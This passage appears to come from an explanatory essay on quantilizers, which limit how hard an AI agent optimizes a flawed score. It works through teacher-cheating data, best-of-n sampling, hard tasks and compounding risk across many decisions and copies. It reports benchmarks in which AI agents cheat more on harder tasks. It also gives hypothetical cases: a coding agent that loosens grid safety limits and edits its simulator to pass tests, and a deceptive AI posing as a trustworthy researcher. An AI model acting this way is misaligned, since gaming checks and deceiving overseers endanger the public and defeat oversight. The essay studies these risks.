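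| Classes | Reading, regular test | Reading, retest | Math, regular test | Math, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, strange answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Strange answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Random (both subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected cheats lost more than half of their reading gain on the retest. The classes with large gains and normal answers kept nearly all of theirs, so high scores did not always come from cheating. In reading, the suspected cheats scored well above these honest classes, so a rule that skipped the highest gains might have separated the two groups. In math, the two groups scored almost the same, so that rule would have excluded some of the best teachers along with the cheats.

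The second row shows teachers who cheated but whose classes would not have reached the top. Jacob and Levitt had guessed that these were weak teachers covering up a bad year, and the retest results fit that guess. A quantilizer with a small $q$ would discard most of these classes, because cheating had raised their scores only to about average.

If the school system had ranked these classes by the retest, the honest high scorers would have come first in both subjects. A score that people can't easily fake lowers amplification without any change to $q$, but it doesn't help with harmful actions that raise the score in other ways.

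### How incentives change the base distribution

Until 1996, the Chicago scores were mainly a way for teachers and parents to see how children were doing. The district then began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached the national norm in reading, and holding back students in certain grades who scored below a minimum. Schools on probation risked closure and the dismissal of their staff.

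Cheating increased in the classes under the most pressure. For a class whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, Jacob and Levitt estimate that the probation rule raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points, and that the rule on holding students back raised it by about 0.65 points. These increases are large relative to the average rate, which was 1.1% by the same strict definition. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change.

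Opportunity also made a difference. Teachers who gave the test to their own students were about 50% more likely to cheat than other teachers. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, probably because the grades took different tests and a teacher would have had to keep track of two sets of correct answers.

If these teachers had already been rewarded for the same score, a quantilizer built on their behavior would therefore start from a higher base cost, which selection would then multiply. Designers can reduce the problem by recording people who have no stake in the score, such as teachers from before 1996. But those people may try less hard to do the job well, and we cannot estimate from the Chicago data how much useful effort designers would lose.

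### Accidents and shortcuts

In the dice and school-test examples, people choose acts because they raise a score, but much everyday harm comes from mistakes that benefit nobody. If a hospital scores drug orders on speed and price, ordering the wrong one of two similar drugs is usually no faster or cheaper than ordering the right one, so amplification should be about 1. It would be lower if some of the mistakes reduced the score.

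Haste, however, raises both the score and the risk. Suppose a delivery company scores trips by how soon the driver is likely to arrive. Its drivers speed badly on 1% of trips and are ten times as likely to kill someone on those trips as on others (both figures are invented). At $q = 0.01$ the agent would keep only the speeding trips. Those trips account for about 9% of the expected deaths, so amplification would be about 9, well below the ceiling of 100.

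A quantilizer ranks actions by their expected score, so the speeding trip still ranks near the top despite the risk of a crash that would stop the van from arriving. Even at ten times the usual risk, a fatal crash is so unlikely that it barely changes the expected arrival time.

Amplification in this example stays at 9 even if $q$ falls to 0.001, as long as all the speeding trips are equally dangerous. Careful drivers also have fatal accidents, which limits how much more dangerous speeders can be than average. Fraud has no such limit, because honest employees commit none of it. For an agent that manages investments and is scored on the fees it earns, designers should probably plan for nearly the full multiplier, since the agent can earn fees by cheating clients.

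A single amplification figure is therefore misleading for any real job. The pharmacist's wrong drug, hurried check and stolen opioids would each need their own estimate, and a score that rewarded low spending might favor hurried checks but have no effect on wrong drugs. Designers could estimate the base cost separately for each kind of harm and use the full multiplier only where the harm helps the score or where they have no evidence about whether it does.

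### Carey's three control tasks

In Carey's 2019 experiments, which used small networks, quantilizing clearly beat imitation only on the hopping task. The results also depended on whether high-scoring human behavior was good behavior. The human recordings suggest why selection helped on that task and not on the others.

Carey recorded 901 attempts at the car task, all played by hand, and Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 attempts at making the simulated robot hop. The 380 pinball games came from an existing collection of human play. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ therefore had about 38 attempts to learn from in the hopping task, nine in the car task and four in pinball.

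The score rewarded leaning forward, which went together with hopping well in the human attempts. The top 1% of attempts by lean were better than average at hopping, so the agent with $q = 0.01$ had good examples to copy. Agents with larger $q$ did not improve much on imitation. An agent that learned to maximize the lean without copying anyone leaned forward and fell over.

People's hopping thus fits the favorable part of the first sketch, where high-scoring actions still have low hidden costs. Leaning was disastrous at its extreme, but the human players never went that far. Their recordings showed no range of scores where a higher score meant a worse result, at least none that could be detected from the top 1%.

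The other two tasks are harder to interpret. In the car task, agents with smaller $q$ scored higher on the faulty measure but were no better than imitation at reaching the finish line. In pinball, shrinking $q$ produced no clear rise even in the faulty score, so the agents had apparently not learned to copy the better games. Poor copying could explain that result even if the human games contained nothing harmful.

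The quantilizers outperformed the maximizers, but this is weak evidence about amplification, because the maximizers could take actions that no human player had taken.

The theorem also didn't cover the hopping task, because actions in that task could have hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. The successful agent relied on a score that happened to correlate with human skill, and designers can't assume such a correlation when they don't know what the score leaves out.

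### Taking the best of several samples

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simpler method related to quantilizing. It draws $n$ actions from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest score. Developers often use it with language models. The model writes several answers, a second model scores them, and the user receives the answer with the highest score.

Its ceiling is easy to derive. An action can win only if it appears among the $n$ samples. Each sample is action $a$ with probability $\gamma(a)$, so the chance that $a$ appears at least once is

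$$1 - (1 - \gamma(a))^n \le n\,\gamma(a).$$

Taking the best of $n$ actions makes no action more than $n$ times as likely as before, so the expected hidden cost is at most $n$ times the base cost, by the same argument as for a quantilizer. For the best of 100, the bound is the same as for a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$.

The quantilizer always picks from the top 1%, but the best of 100 samples falls there only about 63% of the time and otherwise usually falls just below. So for the same ceiling, the quantilizer scores somewhat better on average. Suppose again that one act in 10,000 is harmful and that the harmful acts are all spread evenly through the top 1%. The best of 100 is then harmful 0.63% of the time, compared with 1% for the quantilizer.

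More selection can first help and then hurt. In an invented example, a writing model's ordinary answers have a true quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the scorer rates them perfectly. One answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous falsehood and has a true quality of −1,000, but the scorer rates it above all the others.

| Samples, $n$ | Chance that the winner is dangerous | Expected true quality |
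|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 49.9 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 89.8 |
| 30 | 0.3% | 93.5 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 88.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | −4.8 |

The measured score keeps rising as the number of samples, $n$, grows, but most of the useful improvement comes from the first ten. The best of ten ordinary answers is already worth about 91 on average, and no answer can be worth more than 100. The danger grows almost in proportion to $n$. In this example the best choice is about 30 samples, but finding it requires knowing how often dangerous answers occur and how bad they are.

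If the scorer had rated the dangerous answers at random, their share among the winners would have stayed at 0.01% for every $n$, and drawing more samples would never have hurt. The curve's shape therefore depends on the scorer's rare mistakes and very little on its accuracy with ordinary answers. The automated judge of clinical notes described earlier had this weakness.

Designers are therefore better off checking the winners than checking ordinary answers. A random sample of 1,000 answers from the model in the example has only about a 10% chance of including even one dangerous answer, while 1,000 winners, each the best of 100, would include about ten. The model has to write 100,000 answers to produce those winners, but people need to read only 1,000 of them. Designers could check human behavior the same way, by examining the highest-scoring recorded actions before letting an agent copy them,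 much as the Chicago schools retested classes with suspiciously large gains.

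## Tasks that few people could accomplish

Designers have much less freedom to set $q$ cautiously on a hard task than we have assumed so far. If one human attempt in a million succeeds, an agent that picks at random from the top 1% of attempts will nearly always pick a failure, even if its score ranks every attempt correctly.

### How small q has to be

Let $s$ be the chance that one draw from the base distribution accomplishes the task acceptably. The multiplier $1/q$ limits good actions as much as bad ones, so

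$$P(\text{success}) \le \frac{s}{q}.$$

An agent that must succeed at least half the time needs $q \le 2s$, and one that must succeed almost every time needs $q$ to be about as small as $s$.

*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, an online essay, illustrates this with an AI system that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way people do. When it imitates people filling in a grid, it usually gets the puzzle wrong, and so will a quantilizer built on these imitations unless the limit on selection is very loose. If the imitations were right once in 100,000 attempts (an invented figure), a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would solve at most one puzzle in 1,000. The quantilizer fails in this example because the imitations are poor, but the same arithmetic applies to a perfect imitation of people attempting a task they almost never accomplish.

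If $q$ has to be about $s$, the limit on the chance of catastrophe, $p/q$, becomes roughly $p/s$. The difficulty of the task then determines this limit, and designers can lower it only by accepting more failures at the task.

### Comparing success with disaster

Suppose a fraction $s$ of human draws succeed acceptably, a fraction $p$ reach the same score by catastrophic means, and the rest score lower. Catastrophes with low scores don't count toward $p$, so $p$ may be much smaller than the chance of catastrophe that designers would estimate from people's overall record.

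An agent that keeps just the draws that reach the score has $q = s + p$. Each kept action becomes $1/(s+p)$ times as likely as before, so

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \frac{p}{s+p}.$$

The table holds $p$ at one in a billion and makes the task harder:

| Draws that succeed acceptably, $s$ | Draws that reach the score by catastrophe, $p$ | Chance of catastrophe after quantilizing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |
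| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion | 9% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 50% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

People cause catastrophes at the same rate in every row, but how often they do the task well varies. A low rate of catastrophe therefore does not by itself make the base distribution safe. People must also be far more likely to do the task well than to reach the same score through a catastrophic action. If the tolerated chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, acceptable successes have to be 999 times as common as catastrophic ones, and if it is one in a million, about a million times as common.

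The example with ten coin flips had the same structure on a small scale, because honest perfect records were much rarer than false ones.

AI agents also cheat more on harder tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the sliding 15-puzzle, and could cheat by using a hidden solution or exploiting a bug. Each game had five difficulty levels. In Wordle, for example, harder levels allowed fewer guesses. For most models and games, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty.

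*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on standard and harder versions of the same tasks, and none cheated less on the harder versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate rose from 0% to 1.8%. That rise is too small to mean much alone, but the pattern across all 13 models is very unlikely to be due to chance.

These agents don't sample from human behavior, so we can't use their cheating rates to estimate $p$. But the likely reason for the pattern also applies to people. Allowing fewer guesses in Wordle makes an honest win rarer but makes the hidden solution no harder to use, so $s$ falls while $p$ stays the same. Difficulty may even raise $p$. In Chicago, cheating rose most in the classes with weak earlier scores, where teachers had the least chance of meeting the target honestly.

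The ratio is easier to check than $p$ alone, because designers only have to examine the attempts that reached the target score. By the rule of three, 3,000 such attempts with no catastrophe among them put the upper limit on $p/(s+p)$ at 0.1%, provided the attempts are independent. At one success per million attempts, though, people would have to make 3 billion attempts to get 3,000 successes. If nobody has ever accomplished the task, designers have no successes to examine and can't estimate the ratio from the record.

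### When the disasters outrank the successes

Designers might reduce $q$ below $s + p$, hoping to get only the best successes. The next table shows the effect when one draw in a million succeeds acceptably and one in a billion is catastrophic.

| $q$ | Chance that the agent reaches the score | Catastrophe, if the disasters score highest | Catastrophe, if the successes score highest |
|---|---|---|---|
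| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| $s + p$, about 1 in a million | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100% | 1% | 0 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If the disasters score highest, each further tenfold cut makes a catastrophe ten times as likely and has no benefit, because the agent was already almost certain to succeed. The first cut removes the danger if the successes score highest instead.

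A larger $q$ doesn't improve the odds either. In the first row, success is still only 1,000 times as likely as catastrophe, and the agent fails 99% of the time. If it kept trying until it reached the score, it would need about 100 attempts, and the total risk would still be 0.1%, even if every failure were harmless.

The source of extreme scores determines which of the last two columns is realistic. A very high score can belong to a very good action or to an ordinary one that the score badly overrates. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the true goal and the score. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which selecting too hard is useless for the true goal,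 from a strong form, in which it does harm.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) restates the result for a shrinking top fraction of actions, which is what an agent selects from as $q$ falls. If the true goal has the heavier tail, meaning that extremely good actions are more common than extremely large errors, further selection keeps helping. As the errors' tail gets heavier, further selection first stops helping and then makes the expected result worse.

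These proofs cover particular families of distributions, and designers would need data to know which family human actions resemble. The Chicago results were mixed because the suspected cheats clearly outscored the honest high scorers only in reading.

### The trade-off between power and safety

Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a quantilizer is more dangerous than plain imitation to the extent that it is more powerful. As $q$ shrinks, the agent that copies a very capable biologist might copy that biologist on the best day of their career, having the best insight of their life, or a biologist so capable that nobody like them is likely to exist. These draws are increasingly far from the ordinary good people the designers had reason to trust. A language model might also play a deceptive AI system pretending to be a capable and good biologist.

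*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this last danger more generally. When designers ask a predictive model for something beyond what people are likely to do by default, the most probable explanation for the output can be that something other than a person produced it. The ratio $p/(s+p)$ applies here too, where $s$ is the chance that a trustworthy person produced the output and $p$ is the chance that something dangerous did.

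Drawing from exactly the human distribution removes the deceptive machines but not every dangerous source. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. Trusting this researcher would be very unwise, even though they have only human abilities.

As long as $q$ stays above $s + p$, halving it doubles both the chance of success and the chance of catastrophe. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the starting chances. Raising the chance of curing a disease from 10% to 20% is probably worth it if the chance of catastrophe rises from one in a trillion to two in a trillion, but clearly not if the chance of catastrophe also rises from 10% to 20%.

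A commenter on Jermyn's post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of agent when the base distribution is in fact safe and designers "don't need to filter very hard", but were never meant to be safer than imitation. Both conditions hold when $s$ is large and $p$ is small, so the commenter and Jermyn disagree less than they seem to. The commenter expected the filtering to matter less than dangers already in the base distribution.

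Another commenter suggested moving the base distribution instead of shrinking $q$. The model would train on its own outputs, so that the work it predicts from a pretty good biologist would gradually improve. Jermyn thought this was better than asking directly for superhuman work, but still found it plausible that a continuous path leads from the median human to something very dangerous.

The arithmetic supports Jermyn's doubt, at least in a simple case. Suppose each round keeps the top tenth of actions by the same score, and the model then reproduces those actions perfectly. After six rounds, the remaining actions are exactly those that a quantilizer with $q$ at one in a million would keep. Gradual change would help only if people checked the actions between rounds and removed the bad ones.

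Taylor suggests "targeted impact" as a way to escape the trade-off. As MIRI describes it, designers would require the quantilizer to have a low impact only in a restricted domain, and could then gain much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional rise in cost. Jermyn could not see where the improvement comes from, since the method seems to lead to the same algorithm.

An answer in another online discussion argues that choosing an action at the 99th percentile is fine for stacking blocks, but that an agent meant to cure cancer or supervise the training of a superhuman AI has to do something unlikely, so designers can't also restrict it to likely actions.

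This is a good objection to using $q = 0.01$ for such tasks, but a quantilizer with a tiny $q$ can do very unlikely things. It then matters which ones it does. In MIRI's cancer example, people would rarely choose a plan that replaces cancer with another fatal illness, but plans that really cure cancer are also extremely rare.

Suppose one human research plan in 100 million would cure a common cancer, and one in 10 billion would lower its rate just as much by killing the patients (both figures are invented). A quantilizer that kept only these plans would choose the lethal kind about 1% of the time. If the two kinds were equally rare, it would do so half the time. Splitting the research into easier steps would allow a larger $q$ at each step, but the $1/q$ multipliers can compound across steps.

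### Counting selection in bits

Each time an agent discards the worse half of its options, it uses one bit of selection. A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction $q$ of its options therefore uses $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which is about 6.6 bits for the top 1% and 20 bits for the top millionth. Jermyn considers this a small gain for the computation required, because best-of-$n$ sampling needs about $1/q$ samples to achieve it, or a million for 20 bits. The commenter who defended quantilizers suggested training a second model on the filtered outputs, which could avoid drawing that many samples for every action.

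One online essay goes further and argues that a quantilizer is practically the same as a perfect optimizer that has to describe its strategy in $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. The argument has two halves:

1. Take the best strategy that $n$ bits can describe. If random strategies work like random strings of bits, about one in $2^n$ of them will carry out this strategy. A quantilizer that keeps the top $2^{-n}$ of random strategies therefore does at least as well.
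2. Now give the optimizer a program that produces a fixed, random-looking list of strategies. Among the first few times $2^n$ entries, at least one will almost certainly be in the top $2^{-n}$. Stating its position on the list takes about $n$ bits, so the optimizer does at least as well as a typical choice by the quantilizer.

Both halves are true up to a constant number of extra bits, such as those needed for the program. The essay notes that MIRI had already considered controlling an AI system by restricting its inputs and outputs and was generally dissatisfied with the idea. The essay concludes that quantilizers are a failure.

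One reply is that the argument assumes a random base distribution. Someone in the discussion gave the example of a humanoid robot trying to make coffee. Nearly all random signals to its motors would leave it twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer would need an extremely small $q$ to get any coffee. But if people steering the robot with a joystick make coffee about half the time, a quantilizer that samples from the top 25% of their attempts should do better than they do, using only two bits of selection.

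The second half of the argument still works with a human base distribution, but the optimizer then chooses among things people would do. Twenty bits can fix only two and a half characters of random text, at eight bits each, but they can select roughly the best of a million complete human plans. A few bits can therefore give the optimizer far more ability with a human base than with random text, including the ability some people already have to do harm.

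Finding a one-in-a-million success takes about 20 bits, and finding a one-in-a-billion catastrophe takes about 30. The ten-bit gap corresponds to the 1,000-to-one odds in the earlier table. Limiting the number of bits protects people only if reaching the score harmlessly takes far fewer bits than reaching it harmfully.

### What a small amount of optimization can gain

On hard tasks, the danger comes from strong selection. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that weak selection can be worth having for agents that start from a harmless base.

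Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best expected result from a policy chosen with no information about the world or the designers' wishes. For example, a robot run by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The "primordial value" is the expected result when an agent that knows the world perfectly pursues the best goal anyone could pick without knowing the designers' wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the world for an essentially arbitrary purpose. In the cases they have in mind, the primordial value is far below the contemporary value, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

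On this definition, catastrophes result from an agent's competence. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would almost never write a change that the company accepted. A highly capable agent scored on the number of outages and on simulated tests could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passed. The grid would have fewer outages but a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

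Their first theorem gives conditions under which a score that is safe for such a capable agent must contain a prohibitive amount of information about what the designers want. It needs this much because any particular good outcome may be unattainable, so the score has to rank a very long list of alternatives correctly. The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, though an extension lets outcomes within known groups share a value.

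With an imperfect score, then, the remedy is to hold the agent back. Marklund and colleagues start from a distribution $P_0$ that gives equal probability to all the best uninformed policies. The agent gains from a higher score but pays a penalty for moving away from $P_0$, which leads it to choose each policy $\pi$ with probability

$$P_\lambda(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda U(\pi)}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the agent follows the base, and as $\lambda$ grows it optimizes harder. The theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, holds for any limit on information, however tight. If some of the base policies are sometimes truly better than others, then some score within the limit and some positive $\lambda$ give a better expected result than the base.

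The proof uses a score equal to a small multiple $\eta$ of the true reward plus independent noise. As $\lambda$ increases, the true value at first rises at a rate of $\eta$ times the average variance in true value among the base policies. For example, if two equally likely policies are worth 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the initial rate is 0.001 per unit of $\lambda$. The gain is tiny but positive because the noise favors good and bad policies equally.

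The uninformed policies are safe because they lack knowledge, but a human base comes from people who know a great deal about the world. Engineers who run a real grid already know how to loosen a safety limit, so we cannot use the theorem to work out how often they would do so.

The assumption that the score's errors are independent noise is also doubtful for human actions. The first small push toward higher scores changes the average true value at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true value in the base distribution. This covariance is positive if better-scoring actions tend to be truly better, which independent noise guarantees on average. But if the score overrates harmful actions such as fraud, and the harm is severe enough, the covariance is negative and even the first push makes things worse.

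The method isn't quite quantilizing, either. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* places the two in one family of penalties for moving away from a base distribution. The quantilizer's penalty depends on the action whose probability has grown by the largest factor, while Marklund and colleagues' penalty averages over actions. An agent under the averaged penalty can make a few actions vastly more likely, because that factor has no fixed limit like the quantilizer's $1/q$.

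The main limitation is that the theorem guarantees an improvement only for some small enough $\lambda$. To make a one-in-a-million success as likely as all other outcomes combined, the factor $e^{\lambda U}$ has to favor it by a million to one, so $\lambda$ times its advantage in score must be about 14. The slope at $\lambda = 0$ doesn't show whether the agent is still better than the people it started from when $\lambda$ is that large.

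## Many decisions and many copies

Curing a disease or running a business takes many decisions. An agent that quantilizes each one separately can move much further from human behavior than it could in a single decision with the same $q$, because the multiplier applies again at every step.

### How the multiplier compounds

Each decision can make the chosen action up to $1/q$ times as likely as it was among people. A whole sequence of $n$ decisions can therefore become up to

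$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^n$$

times as likely. For $q = 0.5$ and $n = 20$, that is 1,048,576. With $q = 0.01$, three decisions are enough to reach a million.

Suppose a trader buys or sells one share every minute, with equal probability. Twenty purchases in a row would happen about once in a million tries. If the score slightly favors buying each time, an agent with $q = 0.5$ is certain to make all 20 purchases. Nobody would object to any single purchase, but a long run of them could move the price.

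Taylor compares separate and joint choices using an agent that plays two games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution is uniform, and $q$ is 1/8. If the agent quantilizes each game separately, both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1. If it quantilizes the pair, it picks at random from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which make up one eighth of all possible pairs.

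Suppose all the hidden cost lies in the corner where both numbers are at least 0.875. The base distribution lands there one time in 64. The separate quantilizer always lands there, so its expected cost is 64 times the base cost. The joint quantilizer lands there one time in eight, so its expected cost is 8 times the base cost, which matches the single-decision bound.

The separate quantilizer also scores higher, averaging 1.875 against about 1.67, but only because it keeps a smaller fraction of pairs. A joint quantilizer that kept the top 1/64 of pairs would have the same ceiling of 64 and would average slightly more, about 1.88.

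### When costs add up

Separate choices are safe again if the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual decisions, a condition Taylor calls the additive cost constraint. Each decision has an expected cost of at most $k/q$, so $n$ decisions have a total expected cost of at most $nk/q$. This is again $1/q$ times the expected cost if people made the same decisions, which is $nk$.

The assumption is reasonable for many everyday harms. Giving one patient the wrong drug, for example, rarely makes a pharmacist's mistake with another patient any worse. But Taylor's second example shows that the assumption can fail badly.

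In one thought experiment, an AI system buys or sells one share of Google each minute, and the base distribution gives each option a 50% chance. Another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, then runs the record as a program after a million trades. If the trades spelled out the code of a hostile AI, the result could be catastrophic, even though each trade was at most twice as likely as under the base distribution. The additive assumption would imply that the system was at most twice as costly as random trading, yet random trading would produce that exact program with a probability of only one in $2^{1,000,000}$.

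Taylor concedes that separate quantilizing would not lead to this outcome, because an agent that ranks each trade by its profit has no reason to spell out a program. The example still shows a weakness in the assumption, since an agent could respect the additive limit and spell out the program anyway. Taylor suspects that separate quantilizing is usually harmless, and leaves open whether some weaker assumption could allow it while ruling out the hostile program.

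Some harms have a threshold. For example, a bank can survive 50 bad loans but not 500. An agent can also change its own situation. Suppose a driver is equally likely, each second, to speed up or slow down a little. An agent with $q = 0.5$ whose goal is to arrive early will speed up every second, and within a minute it will be driving faster than almost anyone does. At that speed, the same small movement of the steering wheel is far more dangerous, so a base cost measured at normal speeds no longer applies, even if we count the cost of each second separately.

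### Choosing a whole policy

One remedy is to treat the agent's entire policy (its rule for behaving) as a single action, which is how Carey describes multi-step tasks. The multiplier then applies only once, but to the harm people do over the whole run.

This remedy also removes much of the benefit. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 unrelated decisions whose scores follow a bell curve. Quantilizing each decision at $q = 0.01$ raises the average score per decision by about 2.7 standard deviations. Keeping the top 1% of whole runs raises it by only 0.027 standard deviations, because good and bad luck mostly cancel within a run. Real people differ in skill, so the best human runs would beat the average by more than this, but the agent would still gain much less than from quantilizing each decision.

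*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a quantilizing agent that makes one random choice for the whole run. Its world has $N$ situations, or states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. In at most $m$ of them, the agent observes a false reward. For instance, standing in the shower might short-circuit a household robot's sensor and give it the maximum reading. The agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, goes there and stays.

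The guarantee for this agent requires a generous world. The agent must be able to reach every state and stay there, and good states must be common: at least half must truly pay 0.5 or more, at least a tenth must pay 0.9 or more, and so on. The agent then has at least $(1-\delta)N$ states to choose from, of which at most $m$ are false, so its average true reward is at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{m/N}{1-\delta}\right).$$

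The best choice is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{m/N}$, which guarantees $(1 - \sqrt{m/N})^2$. If 0.1% of the states are false, the agent gets at least 0.94, at most about 0.06 less than an agent that knew everything.

In most tasks the agent cannot stay in a good state, so it has to choose among policies. Picking at random from the highest-scoring policies doesn't work well, because if there are many routes into and out of a state with a false reward, policies that follow different routes can all owe their high scores to that state. Everitt and colleagues' general agent therefore assigns separate groups of rewarding states to different policies and is more likely to pick a policy that collects its reward from many states. The guarantee becomes weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states. The design is also impractical, because the agent must first estimate the value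 of every policy.

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple agent in a small grid. One false tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, while one, two or four good tiles were worth 0.9. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps:

| Good tiles | Ordinary learning agent | Quantilizer, $\delta = 0.2$ | Quantilizer, $\delta = 0.5$ | Quantilizer, $\delta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
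| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The ordinary agent settled on the false tile. The quantilizer did much better when good tiles outnumbered false ones, but its results varied widely because a run never recovers from an unlucky first choice. The value recommended for this grid under the theorem, $\delta = 0.8$, worked badly when there was only one good tile. A grid with one good tile has far fewer good states than the theorem requires.

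This agent chooses evenly among states instead of copying anyone, so its safety depends on good states being much more common than false ones, not on human conduct. Similarly, a quantilizer on a hard task needs acceptable successes to be much more common than catastrophic ones.

### Limiting where the agent spends its time

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, keeps the human baseline but applies the limit to the situations an agent gets into. Kosoy calls the method quantilal control. It assumes that each state $s$ has an unknown, non-negative penalty and that the penalties add up over time, with later ones counting for less. Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that the agent's policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, weighted in the same way, and let $Z_\sigma(s)$ be the share for the human policy $\sigma$. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

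$$\text{expected reward} \;-\; \eta \,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)},$$

where $\eta$ sets how much the designers worry about hidden penalties.

The ratio has the same role as $1/q$. If the share of time the agent spends in each state is at most 20 times the share people spend there, its expected penalty is at most 20 times theirs, however many decisions it makes. A car that sped up every second would soon reach speeds at which people almost never drive. The ratio at those speeds would be enormous, so the agent would slow down unless the reward was worth it.

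Kosoy also proved that the agent can follow the best such policy without remembering its past, and that a computer can find the policy in a time that grows manageably with the number of states. But the method assumes that the world is finite, that the agent already understands it, and that each state includes everything that matters for the harm. In the share-trading example, a state would have to include the full record of trades, and there are $2^{1,000,000}$ possible records of a million trades.

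Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested a related idea in *Correlated Proxies*. Developers of language models commonly penalize a model for choosing different words than the original model would have. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalized agents for visiting different states, and taking different actions there, than a trusted base policy would. If the score correlates with true value under the base policy, this penalty gives a provable lower limit on the agent's improvement. It led to better true results than the base policy in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood sugar control, and in training a language model. In some of these settings, the usual penalty on action choices was hard to tune because it either let the agent game the score or prevented much improvement.

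That success may not carry over to every task. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether any penalty strength would rank a truly better policy above both a safe starting policy and one that gamed the score, using ten training runs in each of four small grid worlds. With one way of turning learned values into actions, no such strength existed in any run in three of the four worlds. With another, it existed in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the world. In the runs where no strength worked, staying close to safe behavior also ruled out the real improvements. No penalty of this kind can help if cheating departs less from human behavior than doing the job well does.

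### A million decisions a day

Even if costs do add up, the number of decisions can make a tiny risk large. If one human decision causes a catastrophe with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ quantilized decisions cause at least one is at most

$$\frac{np}{q},$$

provided that $p$ holds in every situation the agent meets.

Suppose that people cause a catastrophe once in a trillion decisions, so $p = 10^{-12}$. People making a million such decisions a day would cause one about every 2,700 years. For an agent with $q = 0.001$ making the same million decisions, the limit is

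$$\frac{10^6 \times 10^{-12}}{10^{-3}} = 10^{-3},$$

or 0.1% a day. If the agent reached that limit every day, and the days were independent, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 31%.

The number $n$ has to include the decisions of every copy of the agent. A thousand copies that each make 1,000 decisions a day carry the same total risk as one copy that makes a million a day. A hospital that buys one copy might reasonably accept its share of the risk, but a developer who sells 10,000 copies is responsible for the total risk from all of them.

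Everyday harms grow in the same way. If one system drove every mile that Americans drive in a year and quantilized each one at $q = 0.001$, the bound would allow about 37 million deaths instead of about 37,000.

### Errors that happen together

We have assumed so far that the human rate of harm stays the same when one system makes the decisions of millions of people. The average rate might stay the same even if the pattern of harm became much worse.

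If a million pharmacists each approve one order a day and make a fatal error once in a million orders, one patient dies each day on average. Suppose a single system instead approves all million orders and has a one-in-a-million chance, each day, of making the same fatal error in every one. The average is the same, but there would typically be no deaths for centuries and then a million at once. Designers would learn almost nothing from a clean record of 50 years. Hospitals can also treat one overdose but not a million at once, so the total harm would be more than a million times the harm of a single overdose.

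A quantilizer partly avoids this because it chooses at random. If every copy makes its own draw from the human distribution, the copies will vary as people do. But they all rank actions by the same score, so an error in the score affects every copy. Suppose one pharmacist in 10,000 would pick a certain dangerous drug, and the score wrongly ranks that choice highest. With $q = 0.01$, each copy picks it 1% of the time. In a million orders, the copies would give the drug to 10,000 patients, while human pharmacists would give it to 100. All 10,000 might need the same antidote in the same week.

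Choosing a whole policy makes the problem worse if all the copies use the same draw, because a bad policy would then make every copy behave badly. The designers could let each copy draw its own policy, which would spread the risk without changing the average harm.

### How correlated AI systems are

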